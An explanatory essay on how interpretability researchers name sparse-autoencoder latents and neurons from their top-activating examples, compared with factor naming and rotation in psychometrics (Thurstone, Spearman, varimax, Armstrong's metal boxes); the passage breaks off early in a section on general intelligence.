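# How much extreme activating examples can tell us about what a learned feature represents

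## How a learned feature gets its name from extreme examples

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody decides in advance what any one part of the network is for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One of their most common methods is to pick a part, collect the inputs that produce its highest values, and name the part after what those inputs have in common. If the twenty strongest inputs all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the part becomes the "Golden Gate Bridge feature". Psychologists who use factor analysis have named the factors behind mental test scores in a similar way for about a century.

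People then draw conclusions from the name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for deception, power-seeking and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They also asked readers not to conclude much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without telling lies. How much can be concluded from a name depends on what kind of thing is named and which inputs someone looked at before choosing the name.

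### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and a neuron is one entry in such a list. The neuron's activation on that token is the value of this entry, which the network computes by taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and, in the simplest design, replacing a negative result with zero. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

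A direction generalises a single neuron by giving every neuron in a layer a weight. Its activation is the weighted sum $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_nx_n$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the neurons' activations and $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of weights. A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. There are infinitely many directions, so a person or a procedure has to choose among them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for a neuron, a direction or anything else in a network that yields a single number for each input. The term is useful because the same labelling routine works on all of them.

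Why not stay with neurons, which at least come ready-made? Many of them are polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. That can work if only a few features are present at a time. On this view the neurons are the wrong place to look, and the right directions have to come from somewhere else. (The argument against neurons is less settled than it was. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reopen it.)

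A sparse autoencoder gets the directions by training. It is a second network, and its job is to take the activations of one layer of the model, re-describe them using a few entries from a large dictionary, and rebuild the original activations from that description. The version in Bricken and colleagues has an encoder, which computes the latents' activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

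A decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations from those of the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + W_d\,\mathbf{f}$$

Training adjusts both so as to make a third quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

$\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations that the model's layer produces on one token, and $X$ is the training set of $N$ such lists. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row of $n$ weights for each of $m$ latents. The offsets in $\mathbf{b}_e$ determine how large a latent's weighted sum must be before the latent switches on, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a baseline that the autoencoder subtracts from $\mathbf{x}$ before encoding. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $\mathbf{f}$, is a list of $m$ latent activations, most of them zero.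 The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per latent, and column $i$ is that latent's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$. To form the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the autoencoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation, sums the results, and adds back $\mathbf{b}_d$.

The loss balances reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. The squared distance $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$ is small when the reconstruction is good. The sparsity penalty $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the latent activations, so it is small when few latents are on and those few are weak. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared distance. Bricken and colleagues also hold every column of $W_d$ to length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns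 to match.

There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons mainly through a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and their largest dictionary had 131,072. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Both papers call the latents "features", which assumes that each latent corresponds to some property the model represents, but whether it does is still an open question.

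The loss does not measure meaning or what the model later does with $\mathbf{x}$, so Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could in theory capture structure in the training text that the network doesn't use. A latent also has two vectors, an encoder row and a decoder column, which can differ considerably. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comment appears with the paper, trained a similar autoencoder and found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was only 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. The inputs that fire a latent are evidence about its encoder row, but what the latent contributes once it fires depends on its decoder column.

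### The labelling routine

The routine itself is short.

1. Run a large collection of texts or images through the model and record the unit's activation on each one (for text, on each token).
2. Sort by activation, highest first.
3. Keep the top ten or twenty, with a little of the surrounding text, and mark the tokens on which the unit is strongest.
4. Read them and write a phrase that fits most of them.

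An early version comes from computer vision. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes computing a unit's activations on about 10 million image regions, sorting the regions by activation, removing near-duplicates and displaying the top 16. Some of the displayed units responded to people or text, and one fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did the same for a language model, using the openings of sentences, and Templeton and colleagues illustrate each of their features with examples from its top 20 texts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this step "MaxAct" and formally defines it as taking the $K$ texts in the whole corpus that activate the unit most.

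The procedure became standard partly because it costs little. The model has to process the corpus only once for all its units, and the results are then sorted. Reading the examples was the expensive part until language models began doing it. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million latents of the model GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing such units, now offers search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors, including by label text. One of its labelling methods automates steps 3 and 4 by giving a language model the top-activating tokens and texts and requiring a concise answer.

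The routine also needs no list of concepts to start from, unlike the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). For every unit in an image network, that method marks the parts of each picture where activation passes a threshold and compares them with outlines of known concepts. Each concept's score is the area that the two share divided by the total area that they cover, and the unit takes the name of the best-scoring concept. The advantage is that each label comes with a score, which is 9% for the paper's airplane unit. But a concept missing from the list can never become a label, and nobody has a list of everything a language model might pick up on.

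A unit's top examples also tend to look coherent. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 units from a 16-layer language model and gave the top 25 sentence openings for each to a graduate student in language processing. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, though the bar was fairly low, since a pattern counted if it appeared in three of the 25 openings. They found 3.6 patterns per unit on average, and between 65% and 80% of the openings fitted at least one pattern. A single phrase would therefore have left out part of what was in the top 25 for a typical unit. Some of the coherence may also come from the sorting, because texts that score highly on the same weighted sum have something in common in the network's arithmetic, whether or not that sum has any special role in the network.

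*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* argues that because latents are sparse, only one pattern or concept should activate each of them, so a summary of the texts that activate a latent most strongly is a clue to its meaning. Sparsity alone does not seem to justify this conclusion. The penalty in the loss limits how many latents are on for a given input, and how strongly, but it does not require the inputs that activate the same latent to resemble one another in a way a person could describe. They often do, but this is an empirical finding about trained autoencoders and has to be checked for each latent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, still labels its latents from their top examples but treats the labels as "brief interpretability anchors, not as definitive names for model circuits".

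### What a label may claim

Suppose somebody has labelled a latent "bridge". A reader could take that to mean several things:

- The inputs that activate the latent most strongly are about bridges.
- Whenever the latent is active at all, the input is about a bridge. The share of activating inputs for which this holds is the label's specificity.
- Whenever the input is about a bridge, the latent is active. The share of bridge inputs for which this holds is its sensitivity.
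- The model uses the latent in dealing with bridges, so that changing its activation changes what the model does with them.
- The latent is a natural part of the model, and would still be there if somebody divided the model up in another reasonable way.

Of the listed claims, the top twenty inputs directly test only the one about the strongest activations. They can sometimes refute specificity. If dot arrays appear among a unit's top 16 regions, for example, "dog faces" is wrong as a complete description. But they can't establish specificity, because they leave out the weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues found that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when people read only the top examples, and that the mixture appears at weaker activations.

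Sensitivity is worse off, since inputs on which the unit stays silent never enter the sorted list at all. Activating examples reveal "what a feature does but not what it fails to do", as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, put it. Oikarinen and colleagues have a small example that separates the two measures. Take six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three. The label "pet" has specificity 1 and sensitivity 1. "Animal" also has specificity 1, because everything that activates the unit is an animal, but its sensitivity is 0.5. "Dog" has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0.67. Asking people whether the label fits the strongly activating inputs is, according to the same paper, perhaps the most common way of checking labels, and it gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score.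 (Anyone who goes to the paper should know that it calls specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because it treats the label as a prediction of when the unit fires.)

Labels that are too broad in this way are a practical problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs anywhere else in the corpus, the latent will be labeled "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score when checked on the same corpus. In an informal test, the paper used language models to turn a subset of its labels into search patterns, then compared these with the latents' real activations. About half matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

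When a unit does not activate on a text that fits its label, the problem could be the label or the unit. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They give a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, ask for 10 new ones like them, and count how many of the new ones activate it. In early trials they also included automatic labels in the prompt, and the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

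Finding out whether the model uses a unit requires intervening on it. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires on Arabic script. When they subtracted its contribution from the layer's activations and let the rest of the model run as usual, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Top examples alone could not have shown this effect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a particle physics paper, calls a latent a "candidate" if it is associated with a concept. The latent becomes "validated" if it still picks out the concept on held-out data and survives comparison with matched controls, and "causal" only if intervening on it affects a later part of the network.

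Bricken and colleagues don't take a side on whether such units are natural parts of the model. They write that models might in some fundamental sense consist of features, or that features might be a convenient description after the fact. They found similar latents in a second model with a different random starting point, which inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond one model. This is a different kind of evidence from extreme examples, and it requires a second training run.

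### An invented bridge latent

The numbers in this example are made up to show how much these claims can differ. A latent labeled "bridge" is active on 10,000 passages in a corpus. It activates strongly on a few and weakly on most, so it helps to group the passages by activation strength.

| Band | Passages | About bridges | Average activation | Total activation | Activation on bridge passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
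| Strongest 100 | 100 | 98 (98%) | 10 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Next 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,140 (60%) | 3 | 5,700 | 3,420 |
| Remaining 8,000 | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 0.3 | 2,400 | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,038 (20%) | 0.91 | 9,100 | 4,640 |

Someone who reads twenty of the strongest hundred passages, picked at random, has about a 64% chance of seeing only bridges. The label would then look perfect, even though its specificity is 2,038 out of 10,000, or about 20%. If the corpus holds 5,000 bridge passages, the label's sensitivity is 2,038 out of 5,000, or about 41%.

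Weighting passages by activation gives a third figure. If bridge passages within each band are as strong on average as the others, they account for 4,640 of the 9,100 units of total activation, or 51%, although only one in five of the passages that activate the latent is about a bridge.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what the label is for. The decoder adds $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction, so an activation of 10 contributes a vector more than thirty times as long as an activation of 0.3. Counting both passages equally would mislead someone who wants to know what the latent mostly contributes to the model's computation, and the 51% is more relevant to them. Bricken and colleagues plot activations weighted by their size for this reason. The argument for this weighting is strong in their one-layer model, because a latent's effect on the output scores is nearly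 proportional to its activation. They admit that the argument is heuristic for deeper models. Small activations might matter more there than their size suggests.

For someone who wants to use the feature to detect mentions of bridges, every activation counts as a detection, so the 20% is the relevant figure. A threshold that counts only the strongest 2,000 passages raises specificity to 62% but cuts sensitivity to 25%. Counting only the strongest 100 gives the 98% specificity that made the label look so good, but catches only 2% of the bridge passages in the corpus.

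Weighting by activation leaves out the 2,962 bridge passages on which the latent is inactive. They have zero weight, so the 51% would be the same if the corpus held ten times as many of them.

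## Naming and rotating factors in mental tests

Psychologists were choosing and naming directions in test scores long before anyone had a neural network to study. The mathematics of test scores is simple enough to show exactly how much choice the data leave about which directions to name.

### From correlations to a name

Children who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well on a reading test too, and somewhat less reliably on a test that asks them to turn shapes around in their heads. Factor analysis tries to account for a whole table of such correlations by supposing that a few unobserved variables, the factors, each affect several tests:

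$$\mathbf{x} = \Lambda\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ contains one person's scores on all the tests, with each test rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\mathbf{f}$ contains the same person's scores on a smaller number of factors. The matrix $\Lambda$ has a row for each test and a column for each factor, and its entries are the loadings. A loading of 0.7 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the factor score 0.7 standard deviations higher on the test, on average. The remainder, $\mathbf{e}$, is the part of the scores specific to each test, including luck on the day.

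*Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (Tuazon, Abubo and Olea, 2026) sets out the basic version of the model, which assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with $\mathbf{e}$, and that the entries of $\mathbf{e}$ are uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between two tests is then the sum, over all factors, of the product of their loadings on each factor.

An analyst sees only $\mathbf{x}$, for many people, and has to estimate both the loadings and the factor scores from the correlations. The resulting factors have no names. To name one, the analyst finds the tests with the largest loadings in its column of $\Lambda$ and asks what they have in common. In an example from Tuazon and colleagues, if several questionnaire items about anxiety load heavily on one factor, the analyst would call it the anxiety factor.

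For *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), Thurstone and Thurstone gave sixty tests to 1,154 eighth-grade children in Chicago, analysed the 710 complete records and extracted ten factors. To name the factors, they grouped the tests by the factor on which each loaded highest, ignoring loadings under 0.20, and read through the groups. Multiplication (0.46) and addition (0.44) had the highest loadings in one group, which they named the number factor. They gave three factors no firm name. One of these consisted mainly of three dot-counting tests, with loadings between 0.54 and 0.70, and the Thurstones thought these tests were too alike to reveal what they shared.

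The dot-counting tests had no appreciable loading on the number factor, although counting looks like number work. Two synonym tests loaded on different factors. The one that asked children to recognise the right synonym loaded 0.68 on verbal comprehension and almost zero on word fluency, while the one that asked them to produce synonyms for easy words loaded 0.51 on word fluency and almost zero on verbal comprehension. According to the monograph, "Superficial inspection of a test often leads to erroneous factorial interpretation". A test's loadings also depend on who takes it. A vocabulary test that measures verbal comprehension in schoolchildren might measure something like speed in college graduates, who would know all the words.

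The Thurstones addressed this problem by treating a factor's name as a prediction. Earlier studies had suggested a word-fluency factor, so the Thurstones wrote new tests that ought to need word fluency, such as producing words under some restriction on their letters. These tests loaded on the factor as expected. A "deductive" factor from earlier work, however, did not reappear reliably, and the Thurstones concluded that their first interpretation had been wrong.

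Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe naming as the step of factor analysis that has depended most on the analyst's judgment. They say loose naming leads to two errors: the jingle fallacy, in which two scales share a label but measure different things, and the jangle fallacy, in which two scales measure the same thing under different labels. They propose having a language model turn a candidate name and the questionnaire items into lists of numbers, then computing how similar the name is to the items that load on the factor. This makes the judgment repeatable, but it tests only whether the name fits the wording of the items, and a name can fit the wording without correctly explaining why people answer the items alike.

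Even when everyone is looking at the same factor, the data may not settle what to call it. L. L. Thurstone's *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) reports a study in which about 380 students filled in eleven attitude scales. The most prominent factor had favourable attitudes to evolution, birth control, easy divorce and communism at one end, and those to the church, prohibition and Sunday observance at the other. Thurstone was unsure whether to call it conservatism or religion.

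### Four tests, several sets of factors

There is a more basic difficulty, which is that the correlations do not determine the factors in the first place. Suppose four tests, two verbal and two spatial, have these loadings (the numbers are made up):

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Shape turning | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Paper folding | 0.7 | −0.4 |

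Every test loads equally on the first factor, so an analyst would probably call it "general ability". The second factor separates verbal tests from spatial ones, so "verbal versus spatial" seems like the right name. In this model, two tests of the same kind have a correlation of $0.7^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.65$, and a verbal test and a spatial test have a correlation of $0.7^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.33$.

Now take any matrix $R$ that has an inverse, and replace the loadings with $\Lambda R$ and the factor scores with $R^{-1}\mathbf{f}$. The two changes cancel:

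$$(\Lambda R)(R^{-1}\mathbf{f}) = \Lambda\mathbf{f}$$

The new factors predict exactly the same test scores for every person, so no set of scores, however large, can favour one version over the other. If $R$ is orthogonal, which means that it only turns or reflects the axes, the new factors are also still uncorrelated. For the four tests, an $R$ that turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them is

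$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The verbal tests now load $(0.7+0.4)/\sqrt{2} = 0.78$ on the first factor and $(0.7-0.4)/\sqrt{2} = 0.21$ on the second. The spatial tests have these loadings reversed. Anyone reading these loadings would name the factors "verbal ability" and "spatial ability". The implied correlations are unchanged. Allowing for rounding, they are still $0.78^2 + 0.21^2 = 0.65$ between two tests of the same kind and $2 \times 0.78 \times 0.21 = 0.33$ between a verbal test and a spatial test.

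Each version describes the same person differently. Someone who scores 1.5 on general ability and 1.5 on the verbal-versus-spatial factor in one version scores 2.12 on verbal ability and 0 on spatial ability in the other. Both descriptions predict a vocabulary score of 1.65 and a shape-turning score of 0.45, so the test scores are compatible with calling this person either bright with a leaning towards words or very good with words and average with shapes.

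### Spearman's reading and Thurstone's

Charles Spearman, who introduced the single-factor method in 1904, held that one general factor, $g$, contributes to all intellectual performance, and that anything else a test measures is specific to that test. He could check this because, with one factor, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so for four tests the products $r_{12}r_{34}$ and $r_{13}r_{24}$ must be equal. In the example they are $0.65 \times 0.65 = 0.42$ and $0.33 \times 0.33 = 0.11$, so one factor is not enough.

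According to Thurstone, failures of this kind show only that more than one common factor is needed to account for the correlations. One of these factors might still deserve the name "intelligence", though he did not think the data could show which. He therefore thought that supporters of $g$ were wrong to conclude that the tests were bad, and that opponents were wrong to conclude that there was no $g$. A physicist can describe a particle's acceleration with one force or with three along the x, y and z axes, and Thurstone thought it was equally pointless in both cases to ask how many there "really" are. The correlations determine the smallest number of factors needed to account for them, but the position of the axes is arbitrary.

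Thurstone applied this to twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. The tests formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster. Brown identified the perceptual cluster with $g$ and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat the remainder as a special perceptual ability.

Thurstone dealt with the arbitrary choice of axes by naming clusters of tests instead. Rotating the axes doesn't change how close the tests are to each other, so the clusters stay the same. Nine tests from another researcher split neatly into verbal tests and performance tests such as mazes and picture completion, and he named the groups "verbal ability" and, tentatively, "manipulation". Naming clusters is an improvement, but a limited one, because the clusters depend on which tests researchers include.

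He also had a reason for preferring some axes. If one axis runs through the middle of a set of positively correlated tests, the others must have some negative loadings, as "verbal versus spatial" does above, and he found it hard to see what a negative ability would be. He therefore wanted axes along the edges of the set, where all loadings could be positive, and expected these to match independent genetic elements. The central axis, on this view, was a convenient fiction. None of this comes from the correlations. It is a view about what abilities are like, and a reader who sees nothing odd in a contrast between two abilities has no reason to share it. (Whether a factor on either reading corresponds to anything in people's heads is a further question.)

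### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone's preference became a general rule called simple structure, which is to rotate the axes until each factor has high loadings from its own group of tests and low loadings from the rest. Analysts later used computers to find the rotation. The most popular procedure, varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated and maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor.

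The table shows the effect of such rules on the four tests' loadings. Each cell gives one test's loadings on the first and second factor, and every row implies the same correlations of 0.65 and 0.33.

| Likely names | Verbal tests | Spatial tests | Varimax score | Sum of absolute loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability; verbal versus spatial | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.70, −0.40 | 0 | 4.40 |
| Verbal ability; spatial ability | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0.157 | 3.96 |
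| Verbal ability; spatial ability apart from verbal | 0.81, 0 | 0.41, 0.69 | 0.116 | 3.82 |
| Verbal ability; spatial ability (correlated at 0.51) | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 | does not apply | 3.22 |

Varimax picks the second row and gives the first row the lowest score any rotation can get, because all the loadings in each column are equally large. An analyst who runs varimax will therefore never see "general ability" in these data, however well it fits. A rule that minimised the sum of absolute loadings while keeping the factors uncorrelated would pick the third row or its mirror image. This is Brown's arrangement, in which one cluster is the main factor and the other gets what is left.

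The last row comes from an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to correlate. Its loadings are as simple as possible, but verbal and spatial ability now correlate at 0.51, and the obvious explanation is a general ability underlying both. Thurstone and Thurstone found a similar pattern. Six of their oblique factors correlated, and a single second-order factor accounted for most of those correlations. Verbal comprehension loaded 0.72 on this factor, and rote memory loaded 0.14. They wrote that the result seemed to support Spearman's claim of a general factor.

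Simple structure has long had critics. Ertel (2013), in *Factor Analysis*, says it was an error from the start, and his best example comes from a textbook analysis of blood pressure. The data were twelve readings from each of 90 men, six systolic (when the heart contracts) and six diastolic (when it relaxes). Before rotation, there was one large general factor and a smaller one that separated the two kinds of reading. Rotation to simple structure replaced these with a "systolic" and a "diastolic" factor, which the textbook called the only sensible solution. Ertel objects that both kinds of reading measure blood pressure, just at different moments, and that rotation removed the general factor.

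Ertel seems to be right about blood pressure, but the support for this comes from physiology. The twelve columns of numbers would look the same if there were two separate pressures that happened to correlate. He also promotes his own rotation, Varimin, which is designed to produce complex factors rather than the simple ones varimax aims for. The same complaint applies to Varimin, because it will find complex factors whether or not the world is complex in that way. Tuazon and colleagues object more modestly that a factor with only a few large loadings can still be hard to interpret if the tests behind those loadings have nothing sensible in common.

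### Sixty-three metal boxes

Nobody knows the true factors behind mental tests, so it is hard to tell when a factor has the wrong name. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, avoided this problem by analysing objects whose properties he had chosen himself. His fictional analyst, Tom Swift, receives 63 solid metal boxes and must find a short way to classify them. Swift knows some factor analysis but no geometry or metallurgy. His staff record eleven measures for each box: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound.

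Five of these (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine all the others. Armstrong drew thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4 and length from 1 to 6, requiring width to be at least thickness and length at least width. He used nine metals, with seven boxes of each.

Swift follows a common recipe. He runs a principal components analysis, keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single measure would, applies an orthogonal rotation, and interprets loadings above 0.70. He gets three factors, which together account for 90.7% of the variance:

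| Swift's name | Measures that load above 0.70, or at it (size of loading) |
|---|---|
| Compactness | thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | length 0.95, diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

The third factor is mostly length. Swift calls it "shortness" because its loadings came out negative, though flipping the signs of a factor's loadings and scores together does not change the fit. "Compactness" combines thickness and width, and "intensity" combines density and price. The high percentage did not indicate any of this.

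Adding nine measures, including hardness, melting point and reflectivity, did not help much. Swift found five factors that accounted for almost 90% of the variance, and with much difficulty named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. He would have done better to keep four factors in the original analysis, since three of them look like thickness, length and width, but Armstrong points out that Swift had no theory that would have made him prefer four. Armstrong also notes that Swift might conclude that surface area and volume are the same thing, because they correlate at 0.969 in these boxes. No choice of rotation would prevent this mistake. A very thin plate can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume, but the shipment contained no such plate.

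Armstrong's conclusion was that factor analysis can help to evaluate a theory stated in advance, and that without one "the world will soon be overrun by hypotheses". Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that he had mostly shown what happens when somebody does factor analysis badly. They list six faults:

- Swift used principal components, which summarise all the variance in the measures, where he needed factors, which account for what the measures share.
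- His rule for how many to keep is unreliable.
- He forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although a box with a large thickness must also have a large width.
- He ignored every loading below an arbitrary cutoff.
- He had too few measures related to price.
- Several measures, such as volume, are products of the dimensions, whereas the model only adds things up.

The first fault can matter even in clean data. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* builds a table of correlations from one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Factor analysis recovers these loadings exactly. The loadings on the first principal component are 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, which makes the weakest tests look more closely related to the factor than they are.

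Armstrong's original data were unavailable, so Preacher and MacCallum used a reconstruction of the correlations. They first reproduced Swift's results closely, then repeated the analysis with better choices. Two methods for deciding how many factors to keep both indicated four. Preacher and MacCallum then applied an oblique rotation. Thickness loaded 1.06 on the first factor, width 1.02 on the second and length 1.06 on the third, each with loadings near zero elsewhere (loadings above 1 are legitimate in an oblique solution). These three factors had correlations of 0.42 to 0.65 with one another, which Swift's rotation did not allow.

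The repair is a substantial reply because it recovers three of the five dimensions cleanly, with methods Swift could have used without knowing the answer. But it leaves density (1.00) and cost per pound (0.75) together on the fourth factor. Preacher and MacCallum suggest treating this as a single density/cost factor, which describes the shipment well enough. Density and price are different properties, though, and they went together here because of which nine metals were in the shipment (gold is both the densest and the most expensive of them). No rotation can separate them. Separating them would take other metals, or more measures that follow price and ignore density.

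### From test takers to network inputs

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations as $\mathbf{b}_d + W_d\,\mathbf{f}$. Apart from the baseline $\mathbf{b}_d$, this has the same form as $\Lambda\mathbf{f}$, with the reconstruction error in the role of $\mathbf{e}$. The parts match up as follows:

| Mental tests | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| A test | A neuron |
| A person | An input |
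| A factor | A latent |
| A factor score | The latent's activation |
| The factor's loadings | The latent's decoder direction |
| The tests that load highest | The neurons with the largest weights in that direction |
| The people with the highest factor scores | The extreme examples |

The two fields use opposite sides of this table to name things. Psychologists look at the tests that load highest on a factor, because somebody wrote those tests and knows what is in them. A neuron has no such description, so interpretability researchers look at the extreme examples instead. The equivalent in psychology would be to take the twenty people with the highest scores on a factor and ask what they have in common. They might all be great readers, but they might also all have gone to the same school. Texts are better evidence than people, since the network computes the activation from the text and nothing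 else, but twenty texts can also share things that have no bearing on why they activated the neuron strongly.

The rotation problem also applies to learned features, because each set of axes has its own extremes and they all look coherent. In the four-test example, the people at the top of "general ability" are good at everything. Those at the top of "verbal versus spatial" are much better with words than with shapes, and those at the top of "verbal ability" are excellent with words and may be ordinary with shapes. Turning the general axis by only 20 degrees gives top scorers who are good at everything but somewhat better with words. A reader could find a fair name for any of these groups. The coherence of a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that its direction is the right one, since neighbouring directions would also have coherent top examples.

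Network features are in some ways easier to study than mental factors. Psychologists have to estimate factor scores, and the model leaves those scores partly undetermined even when the loadings are exact. In the six-test example from *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, the best estimates correlate at 0.94 with the factor, and two sets of scores that fit the model equally well could correlate with each other as low as 0.78. The network or the autoencoder computes an activation directly, so there is no doubt about which inputs activate a feature most. Researchers can also change an activation and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a factor.

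Unlike plain factor analysis, networks may also have special axes. ReLU, for instance, acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons' weighted sums are 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by the matrix $R$ above, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the neurons' own axes are special. Even so, a neuron need not respond to one describable thing, as polysemantic neurons show. And where later layers use a list of numbers only through weighted sums, adjusting the weights can cancel any rotation, so no axis is special.

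A sparsity penalty can also single out axes. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, trace how statisticians turned simple structure into penalties that push small loadings to zero during fitting. Rotation doesn't change the fit, but these penalties can worsen it, and the paper describes a trade-off between simple loadings and the share of common variance that the factors explain. An autoencoder's penalty applies to the activations $\mathbf{f}$ instead. In terms of mental tests, it favors using only a few factors to describe each person, without limiting how many tests each factor involves.

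The penalty breaks the tie between rotations. Suppose that two latents usually occur one at a time, so that a typical input has activations of 1 and 0 and a penalty of 1. A 45-degree rotation would make both activations 0.71 and raise the penalty to 1.41, so training favours the original axes. But if the two usually occurred together, with activations of 1 and 1, the penalty would be 2, and the same rotation would lower it to 1.41 by giving the combination a latent of its own. Which axes give the lowest penalty therefore depends on what tends to occur together in the training texts, much as Swift's "intensity" depended on which metals were in the shipment.

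## General intelligence and the step from a named factor to a real thing

Spearman would put an axis through the middle of the tests and call it general intelligence, or $g$. The correlations between the tests do not by themselves show that this axis corresponds to something inside people that affects their scores. Someone who says that some people do better on the tests because they have more $g$ is assuming that it does.

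### From positive correlations to one ability

Nobody disputes the correlations themselves. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. According to van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, it appears in a variety of populations and doesn't depend on exactly which tasks the tests use. The usual inference from it runs as follows:

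1. All the tests correlate positively.
2. One general factor accounts for much of this correlation.
3. The best explanation is that people differ in one quantity that affects their performance on every test.
4. A person's score on the factor therefore measures how much of this quantity they have.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) took the quantity to be a general intellectual ability, and he came to think of it as mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these play a major role in intelligence, but note that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause. They also distinguish psychometric $g$, a summary of the correlations, from psychological $g$, a cause of them. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to establish psychometric $g$, but establishing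 psychological $g$ depends on step 3.

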